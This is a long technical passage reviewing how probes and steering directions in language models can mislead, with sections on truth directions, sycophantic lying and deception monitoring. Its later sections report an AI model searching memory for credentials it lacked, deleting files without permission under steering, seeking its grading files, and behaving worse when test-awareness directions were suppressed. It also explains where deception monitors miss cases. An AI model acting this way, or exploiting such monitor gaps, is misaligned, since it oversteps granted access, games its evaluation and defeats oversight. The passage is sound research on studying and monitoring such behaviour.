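If f and g are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between δ and f is 1/√(1 + 0.36) = 0.86. Even so, an honest text about money would score 60 per cent as high as a deceptive text about something else. With ten unrelated concepts, each as unbalanced as money, the cosine falls to 0.47.

The linear discriminant is closer to f than the difference of means is in this case. Within each class, some texts are about money and some are not, which adds a variance of about 0.15 along g. If other noise contributes 0.05 in every direction, the discriminant is proportional to f + 0.15g, whose cosine with f is 0.99. So neither method is always closer to the concept, because the read-out direction is worse when it has to cancel noise and the difference of means is worse when the examples are unbalanced.

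High accuracy does little to rule out this problem. A probe that detected money instead of the concept would still classify 80 per cent of these examples correctly. The best remedy is to make money equally common in both classes, which removes g from the difference of means, but researchers can balance only the properties they have thought of.

### A direction with no feature of its own

A probe can also work well when the model has no variable for the concept. Suppose that 25 perpendicular features are each 0.6 stronger on average in the positive examples, and vary independently within each class with a standard deviation of 1. Any one feature alone classifies only 62 per cent of examples correctly. Because all 25 have the same gap and standard deviation, the difference of means and the linear discriminant both give an equal mix of the features as the probe's direction. The gap along this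 direction is 25 × 0.6/5 = 3 and the standard deviation is still 1, so the probe classifies 93 per cent of examples correctly.

The cosine between this direction and each feature is 1/√25 = 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees. A researcher could reasonably report a direction that detects the concept with 93 per cent accuracy, even though it is far from every feature in the model.

The same mixture arises if the concept covers a family of narrower ones. Suppose there are 25 kinds of false statement, each with its own feature, and each false example belongs to one kind. An equal mix of the 25 features gives every kind a reading of 0.2 and true statements a reading of zero. If the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.05, a probe can reach 98 per cent accuracy. But if a 26th kind was absent from the training examples and its feature is perpendicular to the mix, it would get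 a reading of zero, the same as a true statement.

One can look for such mixtures by breaking a probe's score into parts. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced the scores of probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness back through a model's transcoder latents. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, a small set of latents that recurred across prompts explained a substantial part of the score. This is more concentrated than an equal mix of 25 features, but it still involves more than one latent. The transcoder may also have split one variable into several latents, so counting them does not show how many variables the model has.

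### What control tasks rule out

High accuracy could also come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, to label each word with its part of speech. They also trained probes on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with each word. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus the accuracy on the control task.

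A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the hidden-layer probe's accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

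*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language, because they give a word such as "love" the same label everywhere, though in real text it can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, which depends less on the probe's settings.

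Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect a probe might use. Mehrafarin and Konstas knew that activations from early in the reasoning were more likely to produce a right answer, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test this, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In Llama, the real probes averaged 0.84 and the controls 0.55, so position explained little of the real probes' success.

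It is also useful to compare a probe with a simple predictor that does not use activations. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe for a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics questions. On the same ranking measure, the probe clearly beat a classifier based on the words of the question. But a predictor based on the uncertainty of the model's output scored 0.727, which was 0.033 less than the probe, and with 135 families of questions that difference could easily be due to chance. The probe may detect more than uncertainty, but its score does not establish that.

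These comparisons can rule out memorisation and simple shortcuts, but they cannot distinguish f from f + 0.6g or from a mix of 25 features, because all of these directions carry real information about the label.

### Accurate probes on random networks

A probe may be accurate even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the language model BERT and 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on the random copies.

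This is probably because the probes used activations averaged over the whole text. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average records roughly which words occur, and words such as "awful" and "wonderful" are strong evidence of sentiment. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is available from the identity of the word and the comparison with random networks measures only what training added.

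Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why probes on random networks are generally so accurate. In a simple example, two units compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) for a number z between −1 and 1. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers z exactly, because one unit supplies the positive values and the other the negative ones. But the activations follow one axis when z is positive and the other when z is negative, so they form a corner at zero rather than a straight line. A wide random network has many such bends at different places, and a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth function of the input, so an accurate probe is guaranteed with enough units.

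Their remedy is to run the prediction backwards as well. A probe predicts the concept from the activations, whereas *reverse prediction* fits the activations as a linear function of the concepts and measures the share of variance explained:

reverse R² = (variance that is linear in the concepts) / (total variance of the activations).

In the example with two units, if z is equally likely to take any value in its range, the probe has an R² of 1 and the reverse R² is 0.8, with the bend accounting for the missing 0.2. Adding units that depend only on the size of z, not its sign, would leave the probe's R² at 1 and lower the reverse R² further.

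Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network, which they either left untrained or trained to report the two numbers. With 1,024 units, probes worked essentially perfectly on every version:

| Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |
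| Trained, without the penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

The penalty matters because reading a number from a direction with little variance requires large weights. Penalising large weights favours networks in which the two numbers account for most of the variance. Probe accuracy was the same for both networks, although the activations formed a flat sheet in the network trained with the penalty and a saddle in the untrained one.

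They then applied the test to pretrained vision transformers, using cartoon scenes in which they controlled the positions of people and animals. Probes on DINOv3 recovered the twelve position values with an average R² of 0.88. Probes on a random version of the network reached 0.33, or 0.66 with a better penalty. The reverse R² was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the random network.

Twelve numbers cannot explain more variance than the twelve largest principal components do, so dividing by that limit gives a fairer measure. In one of two drawing styles, DINOv3 reached 35 per cent of the limit and the random network 5 per cent. Probes trained on one style kept some of their accuracy on the other, though the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65. Pretraining had clearly added position-related structure, but position was far from dominating the representation. Results on three standard artificial datasets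 were less consistent. On two of them, the pretrained network had a lower reverse R² than the random network, even though its probes were better.

Reverse prediction is seriously limited as a test of whether features are crisp or large, because it measures whether the chosen concepts account for most of the variance, which they need not do even if features are crisp. Suppose 64 features are active at strength 1 on each token, and one feature is active on only one token in a thousand. That feature contributes less than 0.002 per cent of the total variance, so its reverse R² would be tiny even if it had a perfectly clean direction. A concept that lies on a curve would also score low, however faithfully the model represented it. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

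They leave language models to future work, and no one appears to have published a replication on a language model by early December 2026. The BERT experiment is the closest substitute, but it only compares probe accuracy and does not run the prediction backwards.

### One direction against a full probe

If a concept has a single direction, one might expect that direction to classify as well as a probe that uses every dimension. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the two on Qwen3 0.6B, using 200 mathematical problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. At the best layer, a threshold along the difference-of-means direction classified 99.75 per cent of held-out prompts correctly, and logistic regression on all 1,024 dimensions had the same accuracy. Nabi argues that the full probe would have done better if the distinction were spread over several weakly correlated directions,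 because it could have combined them.

Comparing a full linear probe with the difference of means cannot show whether one feature or many carry the distinction. For two classes, a full linear probe is a threshold on a single number, w · h, however many dimensions the activation has. If 25 features carry the distinction, training combines them into one direction, and when they are equally informative, the difference of means is that same direction. The two methods would then tie exactly, as they would with one feature. The observed tie does suggest that cancelling noise brought little benefit, but both methods were so close to 100 per cent that there was hardly any room for a difference.

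Removing the difference-of-means direction and training a second probe also would not show whether the model represents a two-class label with one feature or with hundreds. In both cases, the two classes then have the same average in every remaining direction, so the activations are uncorrelated with the label and a least-squares probe gets weights of zero.

Nabi's other measurements are more informative, and they suggest that the direction is not unique. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt was 96 per cent accurate, so much of the distinction may be vocabulary. Nabi treats this as a central limitation and does not claim to have found a general direction for reasoning. In the middle layers, the difference of means and the probe's weights both classified almost perfectly, though the cosine between them was as low as about 0.73. Probes on a version of the model trained further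 by reinforcement learning were just as good, but the average cosine between the old and new differences of means was only 0.45.

### What a probe finds in larger structures

If features are large, the direction that a probe finds depends on the sense in which they are large.

When features are broad, a probe's direction tends to be a mixture of several of them. Suppose a concept in a coarse code of the kind Hinton described corresponds to a point that lies in the zones of five units. Each unit also responds to many other concepts, but every other input in the data lies in at most four of the five zones. A probe that adds up the five units and applies a threshold of 4.5 detects only that concept and never makes a mistake. Its cosine with each unit's direction is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

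Broad features can also affect a probe's direction by accident. Because they are active on so many tokens, a small difference in their average strength between the positive and negative examples can be enough. If a feature for position in the sentence averages 10 in the positive examples and 9 in the negative ones, it adds as much to the difference of means as a concept that goes from 0 to 1. If some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied represent whichever topic is current, a probe trained on one document could find a direction that means something else in the next.

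When related concepts share directions, a probe for one of them may pick up what they have in common. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on small OLMo models in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*. Each probe learned to distinguish one kind of moral content, such as care or loyalty, from matched neutral sentences. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts prepared in the same way. If each moral direction consists of a part common to all six and an independent part of its own, the common part makes up about a quarter of its squared length. The common part might represent morality in general, or something broader such as emotional weight, which the experiment did not rule out.

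These cosines compare probe weights, which can overlap even when the encoding directions do not. Suppose x₁ = a + n, x₂ = b + n and x₃ = n, where a and b are two concepts and n is noise. The encoding directions are perpendicular because a changes only x₁ and b changes only x₂. But the best read-outs are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5 because both subtract x₃ to remove the noise. The near-zero figure for non-moral concepts makes shared noise a less likely explanation of the moral result, although moral sentences could share noise that other sentences lack. Comparing the differences of means would help to test this explanation.

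Probes can also share parts in a more useful way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) treats a sentence as a set of words bound to roles such as subject and object. For each role, the paper builds a probe that undoes the role's binding and then compares the result with a list of word vectors shared by all the roles. On short sentences and strings of digits, these constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones. A probe for "the subject is a dog" and one for "the object is a dog" may therefore contain the same representation of a dog, and neither would correspond to a separate feature.

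The negative examples determine how much of a shared component a probe includes. Comparing sentences about care with neutral ones keeps everything that moral sentences have in common. Comparing them with sentences about loyalty, fairness and other moral concerns would cancel most of that shared component and leave what is specific to care. Both could reasonably be called probes for care, but they would point in different directions.

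A probe finds only one direction within a multidimensional feature. On the circle of days of the week, subtracting the average of the other six days from Wednesday gives a direction that points straight at Wednesday. Wednesday projects further along this direction than its neighbours do, so a threshold between them identifies it perfectly. The same method works for the other six days, and a direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday identifies the weekend just as well, so a researcher could collect eight accurate probes from a single two-dimensional feature.

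The groups of days that a probe cannot separate are more revealing. A straight line can cut off only consecutive points on a circle, so no linear probe in this plane can pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Of the 126 ways to choose some but not all of the days, only 42 are consecutive runs. If the seven days had independent directions, a probe could separate all 126. Real activations vary a little outside the plane, so a probe might succeed on some scattered groups. Much lower accuracy on scattered groups than on consecutive ones would still be good evidence that most of the information lies on the circle.

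### Checks for a stronger reading

Before claiming that a direction is the model's own variable for a concept, a researcher can check whether it is stable. Reblitz-Richardson had only 32 pairs of training sentences for each kind of moral content, and activations with 2,048 entries. To test how much the directions depended on the particular sentences, he planned to resample these pairs 200 times, retrain the probes each time, and accept directions whose average cosine with the original was above 0.8. A direction that fails this check is not worth interpreting. Passing is weaker evidence, because f + 0.6g would also be stable if every sample had the same imbalance.

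Changing the kind of example is therefore more informative than resampling. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested their probes on tasks not used in training. On the ranking measure, probes on Llama fell from 0.84 on their own task to 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of different types. Guessing would score 0.5, so some, but not all, of what the probes detect is common to many tasks.

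Directions can also be compared across kinds of example. If a model has one feature for falsehood, the differences of means for false statements about geography, medicine and arithmetic should point in nearly the same direction. They should be almost perpendicular if each kind has its own feature, and a shared component would put them somewhere in between. The comparison works best when each set of false statements has its own matched set of true ones, since a common baseline could create overlap by itself. Probe weights are less suitable because they also depend on the noise they cancel.

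None of this establishes that later layers use the direction. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied this question using gradients, which measure how much a small change to each entry of an activation would affect the next-token prediction error. They calculated the share of the squared gradient that lay in a probe's directions, and compared it with the share expected for random directions and with the result for a control task.

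In Pythia 1B, from early in training onwards, about 90 per cent of sensitivity measurements across twelve linguistic concepts were higher than the control, so the model's predictions were more sensitive to the probes' directions than memorisation could explain. But for several concepts this sensitivity rose and then declined while the probes kept improving or levelled off. How well a probe can decode a concept is evidently a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on that concept at that point in training.

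Palit and colleagues ran a more direct test on Gemma 2 2B by removing latents. When they removed latents that contributed to the toxicity probe's score but not to the next token, the score fell from 103 to 41 and the token never changed. When they removed latents that contributed to the token but not to the score, the token changed every time and the score stayed at 102. They conclude that the model uses separable mechanisms to detect concepts and select words.

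The result partly follows from the choice of latents, since the first group was selected for having no role in the next token. Removing the latents the two had in common lowered the score by about as much and changed the token in 38 per cent of cases, so some of what the probe reads affects the output. A concept such as toxicity may also influence the answer several words later, which a test on a single token would miss.

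## Using single directions to monitor and steer models

Researchers use single directions to watch for deception and to change how models behave. If a direction is only a mixture, or one line through a larger structure, it should fail in particular ways when the topic, phrasing or purpose changes. Truthfulness is a good test case because researchers have tested its directions on many kinds of statement.

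### How researchers found a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2 models using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". To find where a model stores a statement's truth, they asked it whether Chicago is in Canada, replacing one activation at a time with one from a run that asked about Toronto instead. Copying activations from the end of the statement, including its full stop, shifted the answer towards "true", so they trained their probes there.

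In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Adding a probe's direction to the activations of false statements made the models treat them as true. Marks and Tegmark scored this effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (as confident as for a true statement). In the 13B model, with probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.33, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

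Control probes were trained to tell likely from unlikely final words in text that stated no facts. They did worse than chance on some datasets where the true ending is the improbable one, as in "The city of Paris is not in", so the truth direction measures more than plausibility. But the control's difference of means still scored 0.70 when used to make false Spanish statements pass as true. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in those statements, so the steering test could hardly separate them.

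Marks and Tegmark also could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". The two can be close. In the simplified training data of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a subject's "true" attribute is just the one that appears with it most often, yet a transformer with one attention layer develops a linear code for truth.

### Transfer to new statements and phrasings

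The word "not" caused the first clear failures. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model represents both truth and close association, such as the link between Paris and France. Let t be the truth direction and a a perpendicular direction for association, and suppose association is s times as strong as truth. The difference of means is t + sa for ordinary statements and t − sa for negated ones, because the true negated statements pair a city with the wrong country. The cosine between the two differences is

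(1 − s²)/(1 + s²).

The cosine similarity between the directions for affirmative and negated statements is −0.6 if association is twice as strong as truth, 0 if they are equally strong, and 0.6 if association is half as strong. In the 13B model, the two directions started out opposite in early layers, then became perpendicular and finally lined up. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the association component a, which is why adding negated statements improved transfer.

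Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced the same change through Llama 3.1 8B. They scored probes on the ranking measure, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on ordinary statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4. Its score on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly all of them backwards. By the middle layers, it worked well on them.

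Probes also transferred poorly to harder statements. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the information was present but in a different direction. The harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed to the drop. Changing the prompt also changed the direction. Probes trained on simple facts preceded by "Is the following correct?" were almost perpendicular to probes trained on the facts alone.

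Retraining a probe can't help if the activations no longer separate true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested for this by altering statements and training new probes on the altered text. With the original wording of one dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. Scores fell as typos, stray punctuation or unusual word order made the text less predictable, and after translation into French or Spanish. A non-linear probe retrained on negated statements showed no drop in score, so the earlier failures with "not" probably came from the probes rather than from missing information in the activations.

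Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. But the models also became less accurate when asked whether the altered sentences were true, so some of those sentences may be harder to understand. Either explanation would be a problem for someone relying on a truth monitor.

### How many directions truth takes

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on others, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on sycophantic lying, in which the model first answered a science question one way and then switched to the answer the user preferred.

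A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best specialised probe, so one direction can separate truth from falsehood across all of them. However, the probe's training data included examples of every kind. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the transfer problem, and that combining the directions from other tasks could not recover the best direction for a new one. A probe trained on a broad dataset seems to detect the kinds of falsehood in that dataset much better than other kinds.

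The title of that paper refers to cosines between probes, which can be misleading. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and two probes that differ only in the second group give nearly the same readings. Ying and colleagues therefore compared probes A and B with

(w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)],

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. It explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Some of that is to be expected, because probe B ranks its own test data almost perfectly, and a probe whose readings closely match B's must rank them well too.

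Ying and colleagues looked for several truth directions by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations, training another, and repeating this several times. The first five directions were all accurate across domains. This is weaker evidence for five truth features than it appears, because one encoding direction can produce two accurate, perpendicular probes. In the earlier example, where x₁ = c + n and x₂ = n, the first probe computes x₁ − x₂, which equals c. Removing that direction leaves x₁ + x₂ = c + 2n, which still classifies 89 per cent of cases correctly if the noise n has a standard deviation of 0.2.

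Removing the shared directions revealed others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance elsewhere. These are better evidence that representing truth takes several dimensions, though quirks of wording in a dataset could produce the same result.

Two other papers also suggest that models represent truth in more than one dimension. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate "is true" and "is false" probes. For the better type of probe, the two directions had an effective number of dimensions of 1.93, compared with 1 if they were exact opposites. Part of this difference may come from including statements that are neither true nor false. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that, in small models, the advantage of a full linear probe over a single truth axis grew with the share of facts that the model could not produce. A single axis may therefore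 look more adequate on easy facts than on the questions where a monitor is most useful.

By contrast, Poulis and colleagues think that a well-known two-dimensional result from Bürger and colleagues describes a temporary stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues had found a general truth direction and a second direction that reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues found that the two explained similar shares of the truth-related variance at layer 12, the layer used in the original study, but that the general direction dominated in later layers. So for simple facts about cities, one direction may be nearly enough late in the model. Using a later layer is not known to fix the separate failure on sycophantic lying.

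### Extracting a direction that generalises

One way to improve transfer is to separate the concept from its context during training. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, label each training example with its context as well as with the concept. Their method, CARE, then learns one shared direction w₀ and, for each context z, a perpendicular correction r_z. The prediction for an activation h depends on

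w₀ · h + r_z · h + b.

Training fits the shared direction and the context-specific correction together, and can penalize the shared direction for working better in some contexts than in others. Users can apply the shared direction alone, or add the correction if they know the context.

Karlekar and colleagues tested this with misleading training data. In one task, the probe had to tell singular subjects from plural ones, but 95 per cent of singular subjects were in simple sentences and 95 per cent of plural subjects were in sentences with a relative clause. In another, harmful requests were mostly disguised as role-play or hypotheticals, while harmless requests were mostly direct. The test data kept these pairings, removed them or reversed them.

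| Task and model | Method | Pairing kept | Pairing removed | Pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 | Difference of means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 | CARE, shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | Difference of means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |

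The 6 per cent in the first row means that the ordinary direction had learned the type of sentence rather than the number of the subject. Across 30 settings, including a toxicity task, CARE was on average 23.2 percentage points more accurate than the difference of means. That figure uses the better of CARE's two versions in each setting, and it depends on how misleading the training data were. On harmful requests in Qwen 2.5 7B, with the pairing reversed, CARE's shared direction was only 44.5 per cent accurate at one layer, worse than guessing.

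A more ordinary test used 400 harmful and harmless requests from a different dataset. The shared direction from Gemma 2B classified 79.7 per cent of them correctly, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best competing method.

Karlekar and colleagues did not test CARE on truthfulness. It could perhaps treat negated statements or sycophantic answers as contexts, but a researcher has to name the contexts in advance, so CARE would have no specific correction for an unforeseen kind of lie. The shared direction does carry over to some new contexts. It was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 comparisons on toxic statements about groups absent from training.

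### When steering works

The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing behaviour. In the CARE experiments, the shared direction was usually the better detector outside GPT-2, but adding the context correction often made steering stronger. Ying and colleagues found a similar difference when they steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average, while the general truth direction lowered it by about 7 per cent.

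Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. Their general direction also drew on sycophancy data, and the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm on these questions. A mixture can still be an accurate detector, but steering with it applies all its components at once.

Steering vectors can also fail to change the behaviour they were built to control. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of assistant behaviour on Llama 2 7B Chat. Each vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the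 vector. Vectors from seven versions of the training prompts pointed in distinctly different directions but worked about equally well, so a successful vector is not necessarily the model's only direction for a behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. They measured separation as

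(squared distance between the class means) / (sum of the variances within the two classes),

and steerability as how quickly the model's preference for the target answer rose with the amount of steering. The correlation between the two was 0.76. A longer difference vector raises the ratio, and unless researchers rescale the vectors it also gives a stronger push per unit of steering. But the agreement between individual differences, which does not depend on their length, predicted steerability nearly as well.

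These findings have two competing explanations. Braun thinks steering fails when no single direction represents a behaviour well. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that a good direction may exist but the training examples fail to recover it. In artificial data with one true direction, their measure of separation had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction, and almost none with how much the features overlapped. Because the simulation assumed that a single true direction exists, it cannot rule out Braun's explanation. Cleaner examples could help test the two explanations, since they should fix a badly estimated direction but not a behaviour that needs several directions. If the concept lies on a curve, as weekdays do, even a perfect estimate for one starting point will be wrong for another.

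A good separation score helps decide which vectors to try first, but it does not guarantee that steering with a vector will leave other behaviour unchanged. Steering along one semantic axis is known to affect related ones. Bhattarai and Alhanai used only multiple-choice questions and did not check whether steering made free-form text less fluent.

### A feature's label and its role

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the text that activates it and the next tokens it makes more likely. Two latents can match on both and still affect the model's output differently. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two latents that seem to mean "green" and are both active when a model is asked the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red". Suppressing the other doesn't change this answer, but when the question is about the hexadecimal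 colour code for green, suppressing it changes the answer to the code for blue.

They differ in which later latents they influence. The first connects to latents for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", and the second to latents for writing colour codes. Goel and colleagues ranked these connections by combining the weights between latents with how often the latents are active together.

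They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group, with a score of 0 if it always put the right one first and an average of 0.5 for guessing. It scored 0.457 given only the texts that most activated each latent, 0.381 given the downstream connections as well, and 0.355 given the favoured tokens too. In a group of four, 0.355 puts the right latent slightly below second place on average. The connections help, but with only ten groups the result is preliminary, and the paper presents it that way.

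The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, describes a case in which steering changed behaviour in a surprising direction. An early version of the model lacked the credentials to sign a change to some code, so it searched the computer's memory for them. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading another program's memory. Amplifying this latent did not make the search more likely, as it should have if the latent simply drove the risky behaviour.

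Strongly amplifying the latent instead reduced the search through memory, often because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. Suppressing the latent also reduced the search, but didn't increase refusals. The model didn't consider looking in memory and tried ordinary methods. In some other situations, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and only stronger amplification led to refusal.

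Anthropic's explanation is that the latent represents both the risky action and its badness, so weak steering activates the idea of the action and strong steering triggers the mechanisms for refusing. The ten emotion directions most similar to the latent were all negative, with "hateful" and "disgusted" among the top three. This supports the explanation, but the overlap is slight, with cosines of only about 0.13. The steering results are stronger evidence, and they are consistent with a latent that has one clear meaning, "this is risky", which later layers use in two ways. An engineer could not work out from an accurate label alone whether to turn the latent up or down.

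Other directions in the same investigation had effects one would not expect from their labels. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions.

### Choosing directions by their effect on output

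One way around the problem of labels is to define a direction by what it does. In July 2026, Anthropic described a method of this kind, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For a given layer, the researchers calculated how small changes to an activation affect the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. Combining this average J with the matrix U that turns final activations into token scores gives

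scores ≈ U J h.

Each row of UJ is a direction for one token in the vocabulary. An activation with a high reading along that direction makes the model more likely, across typical contexts, to output that token now or later.

A probe for "rugby" is built from examples about rugby, so it may pick up anything that distinguishes them from other text. The Jacobian lens instead starts from the word and finds the direction that would lead the model to say it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport, "soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". Swapping the readings for soccer and rugby made the model say "Rugby".

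They also compared the lens with ordinary concept vectors, computed from the model's activations after prompts such as "Tell me about rugby". They approximated each vector by a combination of 16 lens directions. This combination accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's squared length, so its cosine with the whole vector was about 0.25. Yet when they used it to swap one concept for another, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they used the remainder of the vector, scaled to the same strength.

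Lens directions should be good at changing what a model says, because the method selects them for that effect. A more informative result is that only a small part of an independently computed concept vector is needed to change the output. Most of the vector may have other functions. A concept can also affect the output without appearing in the lens. In one experiment, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense while the word "past" was absent from the lens. The word appeared only when the researchers asked about the tense.

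The lens also has directions only for single-token concepts, and it may not work on every model. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the simpler *logit lens*, which leaves out J, at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models are far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result mainly limits how widely the method applies.

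### What a mixed direction is good for

A direction can be a useful detector even if it doesn't match a feature of the model. An engineer can measure how often a probe misses deception and how often it raises false alarms without knowing what its direction represents, just as one can test a spam filter without a theory of spam. The measured error rates are a good guide as long as new cases resemble the test cases.

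Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview during training using latents for concepts such as deception. The researchers flagged transcripts in which a latent's highest reading was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. Using a latent for "strategic manipulation", they found an episode in which the model had searched for the files that specified how its work would be graded.

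A filter like this can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100,000 transcripts contain manipulation, and the latent flags nine of them along with 1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers then have about 1,000 transcripts to check instead of 100,000. Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, so a high reading alone would be weak evidence of manipulation.

Tests of this kind can show, for example, that a monitor catches nine out of ten known cases on similar transcripts and flags 1 per cent of the others, but a transcript with a low reading may still contain deception of a kind that the test set lacked. A probe tested on the five kinds of truth studied by Ying and colleagues would have had excellent results but given almost no protection against sycophantic lies.

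Further training can also make old test results unreliable. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction and tested them on sycophantic lying. The probes scored 0.74 on the base version of Llama 70B but 0.62 on the chat version, so developers need to retest a monitor after changing the model.

When no one knows the right answer, checking a direction against a second method can help. Anthropic built a direction for whether Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, but the direction was noisy and correlated only weakly with the output of a tool that describes activations in words. The researchers had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged. In a separate experiment on an early version of the model, they suppressed three directions related to being tested or watched, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly through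 more cooperation with misuse. Suppressing random directions had smaller effects or no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour in tests depended partly on something those three directions carry, even if none of them is a pure feature for "this is a test".
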